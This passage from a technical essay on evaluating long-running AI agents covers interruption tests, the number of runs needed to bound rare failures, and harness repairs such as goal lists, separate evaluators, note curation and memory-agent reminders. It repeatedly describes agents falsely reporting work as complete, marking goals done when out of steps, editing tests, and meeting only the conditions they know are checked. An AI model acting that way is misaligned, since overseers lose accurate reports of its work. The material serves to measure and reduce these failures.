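The timing of the forced interruption determines what it tests. Interrupting the agent just after it updates its goal list tests an ordinary handoff. Interrupting it after it sends supplier 12 a contract, but before it records that it did, tests whether the agent checks the sent folder before sending the contract again.

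Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks that create this kind of uncertainty. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated an action that was still in progress, or whose request arrived twice, in 56% to 74% of episodes. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. These rates don't apply to ordinary work because the situations were designed to cause duplicates. However, an uninterrupted test might never create such a situation.

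### How many runs a rare failure requires

The same agent can give very different results on the same task. One model in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation but does not remove it. Across the 500 problems that Bjarnason and colleagues used, the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model, harness and settings. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not make the results repeatable.

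Averages can also hide unreliability. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. A department that repeats the contract job every month needs the second figure as well.

Suppose 20 independent runs of the contract job contain no false reports of completion. If the true rate of false reports were r, the probability of 20 clean runs would be (1 − r)^20, which falls to 5% when r is 13.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 14%.

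| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure in 20 runs would raise the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate to about 22%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, which may be too expensive if each run lasts 20 sessions. The tester could instead save the state just before the final report and run 300 copies from there. This would measure how reliably the agent reports from that state, but not how often it gets into a worse one, because the copies all share the same history.

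### Events in the same run are not independent samples

Twenty runs with 12 goals each give 240 goals. If none is falsely marked done and the tester treats them as independent, the upper limit on the false-completion rate is 1.2%. But the goals in a run share the same notes, summaries and earlier mistakes. If all the goals in a run always failed together, the 240 goals would provide no more information than 20 runs, and the limit would be 14%.

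The effective sample size usually lies between the number of runs and the total number of goals. A standard approximation is the total number of goals divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of goals per run and ρ is the correlation between goals in the same run. With 12 goals per run and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 4.3, so 240 goals are equivalent to about 56 independent ones.

Ignoring such groups can make results look much more precise than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error for a reading test with several questions about each passage was about three times as large when he accounted for the grouping.

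When there are some failures, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs:

1. Draw 20 runs at random from the 20 in the test, allowing the same run to come up more than once.
2. Keep all 12 goals from each run together, and calculate the failure rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When a test consists of linked episodes, the tester should resample whole groups of them. Mishra and Mishra resampled whole sequences, so an episode in which the customer changed a refund always stayed with the later episode that depended on it. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can calculate intervals that account for such groups. Resampling doesn't work when there are no failures, because every sample then has a failure rate of zero. The limits in the table above are right for that case.

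Runs can be related too. If all 20 use the same suppliers and emails, they measure how the agent performs in that scenario but provide little evidence about others. Miller works through an example in which questions vary evenly in difficulty. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, the tester learns more from a new set of suppliers. The control runs should use the same scenarios as the main test, so that the tester can compare results scenario by scenario and a difficult scenario affects both sets of runs.

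### When a run stops at its limit

Most tests limit the number of steps or tokens, and this can hide premature completion. Suppose ten of 20 runs reach a limit of 200 actions before the agent writes its final report, and in three of the other ten the agent falsely reports that the job is finished. The rate of false reports is 15% across all 20 runs, but 30% across the ten that ended with a report. Without the limit, anywhere from none to all of the ten runs that were cut off could also have ended in a false report, so the rate across all 20 could have been between 15% and 65%.

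A limit can also make an agent look as if it claimed too much, when a scoring rule counts every unfinished run as premature completion even if the agent correctly left its remaining goals open. When a run reaches a limit, some harnesses require the agent to give a final answer, and some write one themselves. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents. The model provider's content filter had stopped 26 of them, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

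If the agent can see how many steps remain, it may mark its last goals done without finishing them because it is running out of steps. These false completions may not occur with a larger step budget.

The tester should record whether each run ended because the agent stopped, it reached a limit, or something crashed. The check on the goal list should include goals the agent marked complete before a cutoff, since a run without a final report can still contain false completions. Repeating some runs with twice the limit would show whether the rate of false completion depends on the limit.

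### What to report

A reader needs at least six pieces of information to interpret a failure rate:

- *Model version:* the exact version and settings of the agent's model, and of any other model that writes summaries or judges results.
- *Harness:* its version, prompts, tools and memory design, including when compaction happens and whether the agent can see its remaining budget.
- *Step and token budget:* the limits for each session and for the whole run.
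- *Number of runs:* also the number of different scenarios and of goals per run, so that readers can see how many independent samples there are.
- *Scoring rule:* the conditions for each goal, when the check ran, and what counted as a claim of completion.
- *Unfinished runs:* how many ended at a limit or in a crash, and whether the failure rate includes them.

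## Changing the harness and testing whether the failures fall

Once a tester knows how often an agent loses track, and at which stage, a developer can change the harness to prevent it. Developers have tried stricter goal records, fresh starts, a separate agent that checks the work, better-maintained notes, and timely reminders. All of these require extra text, time or model calls, and can introduce new errors. The tester then has to repeat the earlier measurements, because an agent that completes more tasks may still make false claims or repeat work as often as before.

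### Goal lists that start with every item failing

After its coding agents declared half-built projects finished, Anthropic gave the first session of a project its own prompt. In that session, the agent writes a list of features, starts a progress file, writes a script that launches the program, and saves the first version in git, which keeps a history of the code. For later sessions, Anthropic uses a different prompt to instruct the agent to work on one feature at a time and record what it did.

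The list for a copy of the claude.ai chat website had over 200 features. Each entry has a short description, steps for verifying the feature, and a field that shows whether it passes. To verify the "New Chat" button, for example, the agent has to click it and confirm that a new conversation opens and appears in the sidebar. Every feature starts marked as failing, so an agent that joins late and finds a mostly working website can still see what is missing.

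Anthropic told the coding agent to change only the pass field and warned it in strong terms that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. It stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to improperly overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a format for ordinary text. The agent can still disobey an instruction, so in the contract job the harness could keep the 12 goals in a database where the agent can change only the status.

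At the start of each later session, the agent reads the progress file and the git history, chooses the most important unfinished feature, launches the program and tests its basic functions before adding anything. The contract agent could similarly read its notes and sent folder, check a few renewals marked done against the register, and then choose an open renewal.

The parts of this design address different problems:

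| Part | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Feature list | The agent declares the whole project finished too early |
| Verification steps and browser testing | The agent marks a single feature done too early |
| Progress file and git history | The next session has to guess what happened, or inherits broken code |
| Launch script | Every session works out again how to run the program |

None of them ensures that the agent uses a recorded fact.

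Anthropic says in a post that browser testing improved performance dramatically because the agent found bugs it could not see in the code. The post reports engineering experience, not a controlled trial. It gives no failure rates with and without each part of the harness, which was designed for web applications.

The checks were also limited because the agent could not see the browser's built-in alert windows through its testing tool, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. The agent also sets the pass field itself and can still set it wrongly, so the list makes false completions easier to find but does not prevent them.

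A progress file can also reduce repeated work if it records what went wrong. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), a tutorial, recommends listing failed approaches and why they failed, and calls this the most important part of the file. Without this list, later sessions try the same failed approaches again. The tutorial describes a project that used such a file while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. After a few days, the program's results were within 1% of those from an established program. This was one project, with no comparison run without the file.

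The tutorial also describes a simple fix for early stopping, called the Ralph loop. When the agent stops, the harness prompts it to check whether it is really done and sends it back to work. In the example, this repeats until the agent writes "DONE", up to 20 times. According to Anthropic, the agent will acknowledge that the work falls short and continue. However, the loop still relies on the agent's own report that it has finished. It could also push an agent that has finished into unnecessary work, such as writing to supplier 9 again. For the contract job, a loop that ends when the register passes an end-state check would be safer.

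### Clearing the context or rereading the log

Context resets stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, but Anthropic notes that they also complicated the harness and added tokens and delay to every run. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't need the resets, and Anthropic described them as "dead weight" for that model.

Resets can also cause new failures. If the handoff leaves out that supplier 12 already has its contract, the agent may send another in the next session. A tester who adds resets should therefore check for both fewer false completion marks late in the context window and more repeated messages just after each reset.

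Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, takes a different approach to lost history by storing every event in a permanent log outside the context window. The harness can fetch any part of that log, such as the events just before a particular moment, or reread the relevant part before an action. The contract agent could use such a log to recover supplier 11's delivery address, which it never wrote down, but only if it had a reason to look.

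Compaction may do less harm than these examples suggest. In OneDayAgent, a harness for everyday office and research tasks, Zheng and colleagues had a model summarize earlier rounds when the history reached 90% of the context budget, while keeping the original request and the latest actions in full. The harness compacted the history in 35 of 104 tasks, and the number of compactions barely correlated with the score. This doesn't show that compaction is harmless, because the tasks that needed it differed from those that didn't. The researchers also never ran the harness without its memory functions, because tasks then overflowed the context or lost information they needed to finish.

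### A separate agent that checks the work

The harness that Anthropic described in March 2026 divides a software project among three agents, because agents tend to be lenient about their own work. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. The planner leaves out detailed technical decisions, since a wrong one would carry over into all the later work. A generator writes the program one feature at a time. An evaluator uses the program in a browser, tests the database, and sends back a list of faults.

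Before the generator writes code for each piece of work, it and the evaluator settle what "done" means. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviews the proposal, and they exchange files until they agree. In the contract job, the generator might propose that a renewal is done when the register shows a signed contract, and the evaluator might add that the price must match the supplier's last quote.

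The engineer gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a video game maker. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, and the harness cost over 20 times as much. The single agent produced the program whose characters did not respond to input. In the harness's version, the engineer could move a character and play, though a wall too high to jump over blocked the way.

This comparison has only one run of each kind, and the engineer judged the results. It also can't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the planner had expanded the request into 16 features over ten stages, far more than the single agent attempted. A single agent with 20 times the budget might also have found the fault. A better control would give the single agent the same plan and budget.

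Zheng and colleagues ran a more controlled test of checking. Their harness can split a request into subtasks, and it can have a model verify the finished product and repair any faults. They switched each of these parts on and off, using the model GLM-5.2 on the same 104 tasks. A model judge scored every result from 0 to 1:

| Parts switched on | Average score | Minutes per task | Tasks scoring zero |
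|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 9 |
| Subtasks | 0.804 | 38.1 | 3 |
| Verification and repair | 0.804 | 29.7 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 5 |

Verification added about two minutes per task and raised the score by 0.033, as much as splitting the work did, but some of that gain was probably chance variation between runs. With verification alone, only 3.9% of tasks, or about four, went to repair. A gain of 0.033 over 104 tasks totals about 3.5 points, so each of the four repairs would have had to add almost 0.9 to its task's score. The number of zero scores also fell by seven, more than four repairs can explain.

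With both parts on, 95 tasks passed verification on the first check and nine went to repair. After repair, six of the nine passed and three still failed. Five tasks scored zero, so the verifier, a second model, must have passed at least two complete failures.

In one case, though, verification prevented a false completion. The agent had to edit a slide deck, but the subtask for changing the file ended in an error. The agent reported the failure instead of calling the job complete. The verifier identified the missing file, and the repair stage produced it.

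An evaluator can also cause repeated work if it wrongly rejects a completed step. For example, if it overlooked supplier 9's acceptance, it might tell the contract agent to ask the supplier again. The tester should count the evaluator's false objections as well as the faults it misses.

Anthropic now sells a version of separate checking as part of Managed Agents. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a developer writes success criteria, and a grader checks the result against them. The grader has its own context window, so the agent's reasoning does not influence it. If the grader finds a problem, the agent tries again.

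Anthropic reports that these graded outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Ten points is the best result, so the typical gain was smaller. Success at producing files rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and its announcement doesn't include the number of tasks or a margin of error.

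### Correcting the notes between sessions

A checker that looks only at finished work may leave a false note in place for the next session. Anthropic's answer is a process it calls dreaming, which it announced at a developer conference on May 6, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Between sessions, a model reviews the agent's past work and notes, looks for recurring mistakes and useful methods, and reorganizes the notes.

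According to The Decoder's article *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, Dreaming runs as a separate job that reads the existing notes and, if the developer wishes, up to 100 past sessions. It removes duplicates and outdated entries and builds a new set of notes, leaving the old set intact. Developers can let the new notes take effect automatically or review them first.

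The most striking result comes from Harvey, which uses the service for legal drafting. Anthropic reports that completion rates in Harvey's tests rose about sixfold with dreaming. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the agents must have completed fewer than about 17% of the tasks before. With dreaming, they remembered ways around problems with particular file types and tools, among other things. Those memories are useful, but we can't tell from these results whether the agents made fewer false claims or repeated less work.

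*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026), describes a case from Pokémon Red. Claude had noted the wrong position for a building, so it kept falling into traps and walking in circles. During dreaming, the model compared the note with the original log, found the mistake and rewrote the note. Claude then got past that part of the game.

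This kind of repair suits the Silph Co. search better than reminders would, because the agent there was following a false note. The repair requires the original log, since the same mistake might have appeared in all of the agent's summaries. The case lacks a control, but a tester could supply one by replaying the saved game with the old notes and with the new ones.

According to the same news report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created 413 memory files and won one badge in 10,000 steps, while Claude Fable 5 kept nine files and won four. Fable 5 saved plans, strategies and rules it had verified, whereas the older model recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether keeping fewer files helped Fable 5 win more badges.

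According to 杨, requiring a model to save only its failures reduced the benefit of memory. This is compatible with the tutorial's advice to record failed approaches, because the tutorial recommends recording them alongside the current status and completed tasks. A contract agent needs a record of which suppliers have signed, as well as a note that supplier 10's address doesn't work.

Reorganizing notes doesn't always help. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the November post, gives results for 25 questions about company documents. Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a search tool and a wiki of linked notes, compared with 53% with search alone. An eight-point difference on so few questions is weak evidence. On another task, where finding a single document was usually enough, the wiki had no clear benefit and took extra computation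 to build and maintain.

The main danger is that curation makes correct notes worse. A model that tidies the contract notes might merge the entries for two suppliers with similar names, or delete a current price as outdated. If several agents share the notes, the error affects all of them. Because the old notes remain, a tester can compare them with the new ones and check every deleted or changed entry against the log.

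### Reminders just before an action

Even accurate notes don't help if the agent fails to act on them. In *Remember When It Matters* (July 2026), Wu and colleagues built a second agent to counter this behavioral state decay. It watches the first agent and reminds it of things it seems about to ignore.

The memory agent keeps a memory bank with three parts. The first holds stable facts, such as task requirements. The second records what the acting agent has tried and what happened. The third tracks progress and open problems, and the acting agent never sees it.

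At each step, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and the bank, and then works in two phases:

1. *Updating the bank.* It can save a fact, save the result of an attempt, change its private record, or delete an entry. It can also leave everything as it is.
2. *Deciding whether to speak.* It either writes a short reminder or stays silent. The harness adds the reminder to the acting agent's next prompt only.

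In the contract job, the memory agent would save supplier 4's new price when the supplier lowered it to €42. It could remind the acting agent of that price when the acting agent prepared the contract, and would send it nothing while it was writing to other suppliers.

Wu and colleagues tested the design on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, and on τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani analyzed. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout. The last column converts the reported percentages into tasks:

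| Benchmark | Acting agent | Without reminders | With reminders | Net gain in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 7 of 85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2 of 85 |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 19 of 278 |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 7 of 278 |

Success rose in all four comparisons, but the Terminal-Bench gains are small in absolute terms. The seven extra tasks could be due to chance, depending on how many results changed in each direction. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if seven tasks succeeded only with reminders and none succeeded only without them (p = 0.02), but a reasonable one if those counts were 12 and five (p = 0.14).

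The largest gains also come from pairing a weaker acting agent with a stronger memory agent. On τ²-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 with reminders from Opus 4.6 reached 61.8%, but Opus 4.6 alone reached 66.2%, so a company with access to both models would have done better to use Opus alone. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet with reminders completed two more tasks than Opus alone. When Opus 4.6 was both the acting agent and the memory agent, the gain was about 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark.

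To find out which parts of the design mattered, Wu and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, with Sonnet 4.5 as the acting agent on τ²-Bench. One average in the table counts every task equally. The other counts the three domains (airline, retail and telecom) equally, which gives more weight to the airline tasks because there are only 50 of them:

| Version | Average over tasks | Average over domains |
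|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Full memory agent | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Whole bank in every prompt, no reminders | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Reminders without a memory bank | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Mem0, an existing memory system | 60.8% | 62.1% |

Constant reminders worked about as well as letting the memory agent choose when to stay silent. Averaged over all 278 tasks, constant reminders led by 0.3 points, or one task. This comparison lists the full memory agent, which can stay silent, at 61.2%, but the main results list it at 61.8%, which would put it one task ahead. Wu and colleagues prefer the average over domains, where the full memory agent leads by 0.8 points because it completed three more airline tasks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that staying silent improves success, though silence may still spare the acting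 agent some unnecessary text.

Showing the whole bank in every prompt was less effective, which fits the earlier finding that a fact in the context may go unused. The version that gave reminders without a bank achieved most of the gain, although it could see only the task and recent messages. This makes memory less likely to be the main explanation, and much of the overall gain may come from having a stronger model monitor the agent. Reminders without a bank scored highest of all versions in the telecom tasks, at 66.7%, but in the airline tasks they scored 62%, compared with 68% for having no memory agent.

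In one case, the agent was about to change a basic-economy flight when the memory agent reminded it that the airline's rules did not allow this. In another, the memory agent pointed out that a text-matching pattern the agent had written failed a condition in the original instructions. The useful reminders often came when the agent was about to change something, such as a booking.

Some reminders were harmful. The memory agent sometimes presented a guess as a fact, repeated something the agent already knew, or raised an unlikely problem that led to extra checking. A false reminder could be worse than a false note because it arrives just as the agent is about to act.

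The design is also expensive, since it adds calls to a leading model at every step. Wu and colleagues tried the smaller Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent on another set of command-line tasks, and the average score fell from 0.709 to 0.693. After they trained the model, the score rose to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench, the trained version raised the success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, or by about three tasks. A developer who switches to a cheaper memory agent should check that its reminders still improve results overall.

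### Why higher success doesn't show which failure fell

Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench measure whether the agent completed the task. They do not count false claims in failed runs or needless repeats in successful runs. An agent with reminders could pass more tasks because it used more of its recorded facts, retried fewer failed commands, or had its reasoning corrected by a stronger model, and the pass rate would not show which.

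Suppose a tester runs the contract job in 20 scenarios with reminders and in the same 20 without them. These invented figures show how success can improve while two of the failures get worse:

| | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that meet all conditions | 180 of 240 (75%) | 204 of 240 (85%) |
| Unfinished contracts marked done | 40 of 60 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Facts in the context that the agent ignored | 45 of 180 (25%) | 20 of 196 (10%) |
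| Finished exchanges needlessly reopened | 20 of 500 (4%) | 45 of 500 (9%) |

With the reminders, the agent forgot fewer facts, as intended. False completion marks also fell, from 40 to 27, but only because fewer contracts were unfinished. The agent became slightly more likely to mark an unfinished contract done. Needless repeats more than doubled, perhaps because the memory agent kept reminding the agent to ask supplier 9 about the terms after the supplier had answered.

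The ignore rate needs careful interpretation because reminders change which facts reach the context. 180 facts reached it without reminders and 196 with them. If the job needed 200 facts, the agent used 135 of them (68%) without reminders and 176 (88%) with them. Reporting this share alongside the ignore rate shows how much of the improvement came from retrieving facts and how much from using them.

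Before changing the harness, the tester should write down which failure the repair ought to reduce and what else it might affect:

| Repair | What should fall | Side effect to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal list with verification steps | False completion marks, especially early in a new session | Required work that is missing from the list |
| Context resets | False completion marks late in the context window | Repeated messages just after a reset |
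| Separate evaluator | False completion marks that survive the check | Finished work redone after a mistaken objection |
| Record of failed approaches | Retries with no reason to expect a better result | Avoiding an approach that would now work |
| Correcting notes between sessions | False and outdated notes | Correct notes deleted or merged |
| Reminders | Facts in the context that the agent ignores | Repeats caused by an outdated reminder |

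If success rises but the predicted failure doesn't fall, the repair probably worked for a different reason. Two extra control runs can help identify that reason. In one, the second model gives general advice but has no memory bank, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. In the other, the acting agent has no second model but gets the same extra budget. A repair that does no better than these controls may still be worth having, but its success is not evidence that the agent keeps better track of its work.

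A repair that shows the agent the result of the register check also interferes with the measurement, so the tester needs a second check that the agent never sees. The second check could cover a condition that the first leaves out, such as the delivery address. An agent that satisfies only the conditions it knows the harness will check would fail the hidden check.

### Removing one component at a time

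A repair that helped one model may be useless to the next. Anthropic writes that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own", and that the assumption may be wrong or become outdated. The engineer who built the three-agent harness first made drastic cuts to simplify it. The simpler version performed worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time and reviewed the effect.

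Claude Opus 4.6 came out during this work and seemed likely to need less support. The engineer stopped dividing the work into stages, and the new model wrote code coherently for over two hours without them. The evaluator now checked the program at the end of the run instead of after every stage. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building straight away and produced a program with fewer features.

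In a test of the simplified harness, the agents built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still found important gaps. At first, users could not move audio clips along the timeline, and in the second round, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. An agent that checked only whether the button responded could have marked this feature done.

The engineer concluded that the evaluator is worth the overhead when the model can't do a task reliably alone, and is unnecessary otherwise. If an agent has a mixture of jobs, the harness could therefore use the evaluator only for the harder ones. The contract agent might renew an ordinary contract without an evaluator but need one when a supplier changes several terms at once.

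Removing parts one at a time can understate their combined effect, though, when two of them prevent the same failures. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, removing either subtasks or verification from the full harness lowered the score by about 1.7 percentage points. If the effects were independent, removing both would lower it by about 3.4 points, but the actual drop was 5.0. When only one part was removed, the other had made up for some of the loss. A developer who saw only the single removals might decide that neither part was worth keeping and drop both. After testing the parts singly, the developer should also test removing both parts of any pair that seems to do similar work.

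The comparison also has to keep the model fixed. If a developer switches to a new model and removes the evaluator at the same time, results may improve because of the model even though removing the evaluator made them worse. The developer should first run the new model with the old harness, then repeat the run with one part removed each time. The developer should measure the three failures separately in every run, because removing a part may increase repeated work without changing the success rate.

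Rare failures are the hardest to test this way. If removing a check lets the agent pay a deposit twice in one run out of 20, ten runs may well show no double payment, and the check will look unnecessary. Unless the developer can run many copies from a saved state, it is usually better to keep a check against such an expensive mistake than to find out in production that the new model still needs it.
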